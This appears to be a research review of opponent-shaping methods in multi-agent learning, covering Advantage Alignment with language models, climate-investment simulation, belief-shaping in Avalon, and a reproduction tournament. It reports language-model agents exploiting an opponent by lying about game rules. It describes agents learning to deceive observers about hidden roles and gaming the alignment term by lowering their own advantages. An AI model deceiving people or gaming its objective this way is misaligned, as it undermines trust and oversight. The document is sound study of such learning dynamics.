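In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They chose it over LOLA because they took LOLA's computation to grow quadratically with the number of parameters. Using vector products avoids that quadratic growth, but LOLA would still have to differentiate through a learning step of the opponent's whole trainable policy.

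In ten-round matches, the models played an IPD with neutral action labels and two games about dividing items. In Split No-Comm, both players see how much each item is worth to each of them and then submit claims. In Trust-and-Split, each player holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the winning hand makes coins worth 10 instead of 1. Each player sends one message before claiming coins and can tell the truth or lie about their hand.

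Value networks are hard to train for language models, so Piche and colleagues estimated advantages without them. They ran several complete matches from the same random seed and subtracted from each return the average return of the other matches. They also trained each model partly against its own earlier versions. The table shows average reward per round in self-play over three runs:

| Training | IPD | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
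|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Removing only the alignment term took the models from near-complete cooperation to constant defection in the IPD, where mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning also led to constant defection in models from the Llama and Gemma families, although all of them initially earned more than greedy play would. The other two ingredients each mattered in one game.

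The trained models also resisted exploitation by selfish opponents. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 26.2 against models trained only for their own reward, which earned 30.0, whereas unconditionally cooperative models earned 17.5 to their opponents' 50.6. A new model trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate with it. Because the frozen model was no longer being updated, this cooperation came from the incentives built into its policy. A new model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

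Reliability is a weaker point. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed output, though these runs were done without any retuning. If β was too large, agents raised the alignment term by making their own advantages negative, so a term meant to steer the opponent rewarded them for doing badly. Training also requires the other player's rewards, but using the finished model does not.

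### A simulation of climate investment

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applies the method to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital on reducing emissions. This lowers the risk of climate events that destroy capital at every company, so each has an incentive to leave the spending to the others.

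At the simulator's original settings, however, even very strong incentives for investors to support green companies barely changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version, a social dilemma exists only when spending is effective enough to benefit the group but not enough to pay for itself. In the full simulator, they found clear differences between selfish and socially motivated agents after multiplying the effectiveness of spending by 70. The results therefore come from a modified economy and are weak evidence of what real investors would do.

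In that version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including PPO with added green incentives. It reached the same final climate risk with less spending, by investing when risk rose. PPO agents trained on the sum of all rewards fell behind once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment kept its performance with up to ten agents. All companies in the Advantage Alignment runs shared one policy, as did all investors, whereas each PPO agent had its own. Duque and colleagues used the better configuration for each method, since sharing hurt PPO, but a shared policy may itself make coordination easier, which complicates the comparison.

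Another possible explanation for the cooperation has little to do with shaping. While agents improve, their value estimates lag behind, so their measured advantages are positive on average. The sum of past advantages is then positive too, and the alignment term rewards anything that helps the other agents, much as training on summed rewards would. This bias disappears when the value estimates catch up. By the same reasoning, it should change sign when returns are falling, as they do for naive learners moving towards mutual defection, and would then push agents to harm each other. It is unknown how much of the method's success comes from this estimation error.

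### Shaping beliefs

In some games, the other players' beliefs matter most. In five-player Avalon, for instance, two secret spies try to sabotage the missions of the other three players. A spy gains if the others believe it is loyal, and a loyal player gains if its allies can tell that it is loyal.

Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS), the method that Sane and colleagues proposed in 2026, treats an observer's belief about the agent's role as the thing to shape. If b(z) is the probability that the observer assigns to role z, then after seeing action a it updates to

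b′(z) ∝ π₁(a | z) b(z).

The updated belief b′(z) is a softmax of log π₁(a | z) + log b(z), so raising log π₁(a | z) by a small amount raises b′(z) by about b′(z)(1 − b′(z)) times that amount. For example, if an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be loyal or a spy, and then sees an action that loyal players take 80% of the time and spies take 40% of the time, the observer's belief that the agent is loyal rises to 2/3. The derivative of that belief with respect to log π₁(a | loyal) is 2/9.

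The agent trains a value function that predicts its return from its own observation and the observers' estimated beliefs. It then applies k belief updates in sequence, differentiates the predicted value after the last one, and adds this gradient to its PPO update. The game's reward determines whether the agent conceals or reveals its role.

A general theorem connects this to LOLA. Let η̃ be any internal state that determines how an opponent acts, and let U be a differentiable rule by which that state changes in response to player 1. Player 1's gradient is then

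∂J₁/∂θ₁ + (∇₁η̃)ᵀ ∂J₁/∂η̃,

where J₁ is its objective. The first term is the direct effect and the second is shaping. If the state is the opponent's parameters θ₂ and U is a naive gradient step, ∇₁η̃ contains the mixed second derivative and the formula gives LOLA. If the state is a belief and U is Bayes' rule, only first derivatives of player 1's log-probabilities appear. LOQA fits the same form, with the opponent's action values as the state. The theorem is the chain rule, so it classifies the methods without showing that any of them works better.

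Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with PPO and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), which pays an agent a bonus for misleading observers at each step. They used Avalon, a gridworld called Rescue-the-General and a four-player version of the Coin Game with hidden roles. The table gives means and standard errors:

| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Coin Game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
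| PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, k = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, k = 1, separate observer models | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – | – |
| D-BOS, k = 3, separate observer models | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – | – |

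Only the Avalon runs with separate observer models clearly outperformed PPO. In those runs, the agent learned to estimate what each observer thought it could see, so it could deceive some players and inform others. Most of the other gains are within the noise. The opponents had trained alongside the agent, and the comparison includes no other shaping method. Sane and colleagues ruled out LOLA, M-FOS and Advantage Alignment as too computationally demanding, which is surprising for Advantage Alignment, since it adds little computation to PPO.

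D-BOS assumes that observers apply Bayes' rule and know how the agent's current policy behaves in every role. If the agent misjudges what an observer sees, so that its log-probabilities are off by at most ε per step, the total error across roles in its estimate of the observer's belief can reach 2kε after k steps. The bound on the gradient error grows with the square of k and becomes very large when an observer is almost certain of a role. That fits the drop at k = 5 in Rescue-the-General. The bounds do not cover observers that reason differently or rely on an outdated picture of the agent's policy, in which case the agent would be optimising beliefs the observer does not hold.

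## Reproductions and head-to-head comparisons

Most of the results so far come from papers in which researchers introduced a method and chose what to compare it with. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues reran many of the earlier methods before entering them in a tournament. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* had already reproduced LOLA's result in the memory-one IPD, but Foerster was an author of both that paper and the original LOLA paper. Lee's team includes none of the original LOLA authors.

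### Rerunning the published results

Lee and colleagues wrote down nearly every check and its pass mark before running it. The main ones were:

| Method and setting | Published result or pass mark | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, exact, IPD | −1.06 per round | −1.04 |
| Outer POLA, IPD | Output of the original code | Same to within 10⁻⁹ |
| M-FOS against a naive learner, IPD | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.475, −2.175 |
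| SHAPER, IPD | At least 3.15 | 2.97 |
| COALA-PG against naive learners | At least 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 |
| COALA-PG in a mixed pool | Recovery of at least 0.5 | 0.035 |
| LOQA, IPD policy | 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the released code's |
| Advantage Alignment, IPD policy | Published cooperation probabilities | 0 of 6 seeds |

Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER on 100 episodes of 100 rounds, while the tournament used 50 matches of 20 rounds, so SHAPER's near miss is not a failure to reproduce a published number. A SHAPER agent trained in the long format earned 3.63 in that format and 2.67 in the short one. Retraining in the short format recovered about 31% of that loss, less than the half required to pass the check.

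COALA-PG has no released code, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Their version shaped naive learners but did not reproduce the original mixed-pool result, in which COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with one another. The reconstruction or the method itself could be at fault.

The LOQA result is hard to interpret. A method that works in 80% of runs would still succeed on at most one of three seeds about 10% of the time. The published policy also appears to come from a single trained agent. Aghajohari and colleagues give its training length as 4,500 iterations in the text and 7,000 in the figure caption, which could matter because they report that the policy becomes less likely to retaliate as training continues.

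Bad luck is less likely to explain Advantage Alignment's six failures. If half of all runs succeeded, the probability of six failures in a row would be 1.6%. But Duque and colleagues released no code for this experiment and did not print its payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs, the usual ones and the same ones with 1.5 added to each. All six runs used this reconstruction, so one mistake could have spoiled them all. Advantage Alignment did produce cooperation in the IPD when Piche and colleagues trained language models with it, so the failed reruns are stronger evidence against the published experiment than against the method in general.

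In other cases the outcome depended on whether Lee and colleagues followed a method's paper or its code. Reciprocator, a 2024 method that rewards an agent according to its opponent's returns, failed on all eight seeds with the formula in its paper and passed on all eight with its released code. M-FOS reached its published score in matching pennies only with the learning rate in its original script, ten times the rate in its paper.

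LOLA's success in the memory-one IPD is well established, but it doesn't succeed in every game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) tried exact LOLA in a game where players can base cooperation on how similar they are. One run learned to cooperate and kept cooperating when the players switched to plain best-response learning. Four more runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed.

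### A learned update rule

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), replaces a hand-derived update with a small recurrent network. After each match, the network receives data on how often each of the five situations in a memory-one game arose, how the opponent acted in it, how likely the agent was to cooperate and what the agent earned. The network then outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating for each situation, and the agent adjusts its policy to match.

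During training, the algorithm adds random noise to y to get ỹ. Let G be the weighted value of the agent's later policies, and let b be the average of G over three replays from the same starting policies. The gradient estimate for the network's weights is then

(G − b) × (ỹ − y)/σ² × ∇y,

where σ = 0.3 is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise raised one change by 0.3 and the agent then did better than in the replays by 0.1, the factor in front of ∇y is 0.1 × 0.3/0.09, or about 0.33, so the network learns to make a larger change in similar circumstances.

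This again uses the score-function estimator, applied to learning steps instead of moves. The derivative passes through the network's memory but not through the game, the opponent's update or the agent's policy adjustment, so it contains no mixed second derivative.

DUOS learned to exploit naive learners in the IPD. By the last of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. To test whether shaping caused this, Lee and colleagues replayed the same lifetimes with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start. The naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS must have induced the cooperation by changing its policy over time. When two DUOS agents played each other, they cooperated in nearly every round by the end.

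The Coin Game has too many situations to make a separate change for each, so Lee and colleagues used a more limited rule there. It sorts play into nine scenarios by which coin each player last took, and multiplies the ordinary policy-gradient step in each scenario by a number between −1 and 1. After training, all nine multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, which makes DUOS an ordinary policy-gradient learner in this game. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the form of the rule, which can shrink or reverse a step but cannot otherwise change its direction.

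### The tournament

In the matrix games, each pairing of trained agents played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. An entrant's score is its average reward per round, weighting all opponents equally and excluding self-play. In this IPD, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

The entrants did not have the same information:

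- DUOS used its own payoffs and the moves it observed.
- SHAPER and COALA-PG used only their own history of play.
- M-FOS and the naive learner received the opponent's policy after each match.
- LOLA and POLA knew both players' payoffs, assumed a naive opponent and fitted a model of its policy to its moves.
- Reciprocator received the opponent's policy and payoffs, plus 2,048 unscored practice matches per update.

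The comparison also included a variant of M-FOS that reads only the last match's moves. LOQA and Advantage Alignment were left out because they had failed their checks.

| Entrant | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 3.42 | 0.048 |
| LOLA, fitted model | 1.96 | −0.08 | 1.49 | 3.55 | – |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 3.58 | 0.334 |
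| M-FOS | 1.91 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 3.67 | 0.194 |
| POLA, fitted model | 1.79 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 3.60 | – |
| M-FOS, moves only | 1.73 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | – | 1.56 | 2.76 | −0.559 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | −0.20 | 1.53 | 3.34 | −0.289 |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | – | – | – | – |

The ranking in Chicken is nearly the reverse of that in the stag hunt. Reciprocator came first in Chicken and last in the stag hunt, while the naive learner came second in Chicken and second to last in the stag hunt. M-FOS and POLA led in the stag hunt.

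Some of these entrants differ considerably from the published methods. The versions of LOLA and POLA that passed the reproduction checks had exact access to the opponent's policy, but the tournament versions had to infer it from 20 rounds at a time. Two POLA agents had nearly the lowest self-play rewards of the IPD entrants, although POLA is known for cooperating with itself. This could be due to poor opponent models or to the limit of 50 matches, since POLA keeps each policy change small. COALA-PG's last place is also weak evidence against the original method, because Lee and colleagues entered a version trained only against naive learners.

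### What the rankings measure

DUOS came first in the iterated prisoner's dilemma even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It lost those six by at most 0.27 points per round and beat the naive learner by 3.07. In the stag hunt, it out-earned all six opponents but came fifth. A player can out-earn its opponent in that game only by hunting hare while the opponent hunts stag, which gives up the better joint outcome. Counting wins would favor that choice, so total reward is the better measure in general-sum games.

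Total reward still depends heavily on which other methods are entered. The next table gives the IPD results, recalculated from the individual pairings. The self-play column uses Lee and colleagues' scale, on which the worst entrant scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Entrant | Score | Score without the naive opponent | Average reward of its opponents | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
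| LOLA, fitted model | 1.96 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 0.43 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 1.72 | 1.61 | 0.33 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.63 | 1.35 | 0.01 |
| POLA, fitted model | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.72 | 2.39 | 0.62 |

With the naive learner excluded, DUOS and LOLA still score highest, but their gap halves, and Reciprocator ties with SHAPER. Much of M-FOS's score comes from the 3.88 per round it earned against the naive learner. LOLA earned less against the same opponent, 2.90, but the naive learner earned 2.60 against LOLA, compared with 1.08 against M-FOS and 0.90 against DUOS. A designer who cares about both players' rewards might prefer LOLA against a naive learner.

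Adding one algorithm can also change how the others rank. DUOS ranked first in Chicken until Lee and colleagues added SHAPER, which almost always drives straight. Against SHAPER, the naive learner swerves and earns 0.98, whereas DUOS does not and earns 0.07. DUOS fell to third, and the naive learner rose from fourth to second. Rankings of fixed strategies are similarly sensitive to which others enter. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) ran an IPD tournament with more than 250 strategies, including those from the 1980s contest that tit-for-tat won. Tit-for-tat did not win this time, and the best of the original entrants came 16th.

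A method can earn more reward and still rank lower. DUOS played Chicken and the stag hunt with the rule it had learned in the IPD. In the Chicken field without SHAPER, a version trained on Chicken scored 2.11 instead of 1.81 but ranked third instead of first. It had learned to yield to M-FOS, and this raised both its own reward and M-FOS's score, which rose from 1.60 to 2.31.

Self-play is a separate test, and it matters if many people adopt the same method. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) found that most of the algorithms it tested earned less against copies of themselves than against other algorithms. In the gridworld tests by Khan and colleagues, a shaping agent with a fixed policy earned 20.2 per episode against SHAPER and 0 against a copy of itself.

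Training partners can matter more than the algorithm here. The M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG agents in the tournament had trained only against naive learners. In IPD self-play, these M-FOS agents scored 0.01 on the scale above, while M-FOS agents that had also trained against each other scored 1.03, slightly more than DUOS. DUOS placed first overall, but it had trained against a varied mixture of opponents, so the tournament compares training populations as well as update rules.

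Lee and colleagues also chose the format and scoring of a contest that their own method, DUOS, won. Some of their choices worked against it, since DUOS had less information than most entrants and faced a naive learner that learned faster than any it had trained against. But its overall win is based on an average of scores rescaled within each game, from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. Chicken therefore counts as much as the IPD, although scores span only 0.22 points in Chicken and 0.64 in the IPD. Only four entrants played all five games, so LOLA and POLA have no overall rank.

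The published evaluations of LOQA and Advantage Alignment pair trained, frozen policies in a league, so they test what a method produces rather than how it learns. Testing a frozen policy can give very different results from testing an agent that is still learning. Against a naive learner, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round over a lifetime while it kept learning, but its frozen final policy averaged 1.42.

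Lee and colleagues also tested how DUOS fares against an opponent trained to exploit it, which neither of the other kinds of test measures. They trained a fresh exploiter against each version of DUOS and recorded how much more it earned than a simple reference strategy. Training DUOS against earlier exploiters cut this advantage from 0.38 to 0.14 in matching pennies but had no clear effect in the IPD. The advantage was 0.89 against the version trained on Chicken and 0.02 against the version trained on the IPD, although the Chicken version scored higher in the tournament. The researchers ran this test only on DUOS, so their results do not show which method in the tournament is hardest to exploit.
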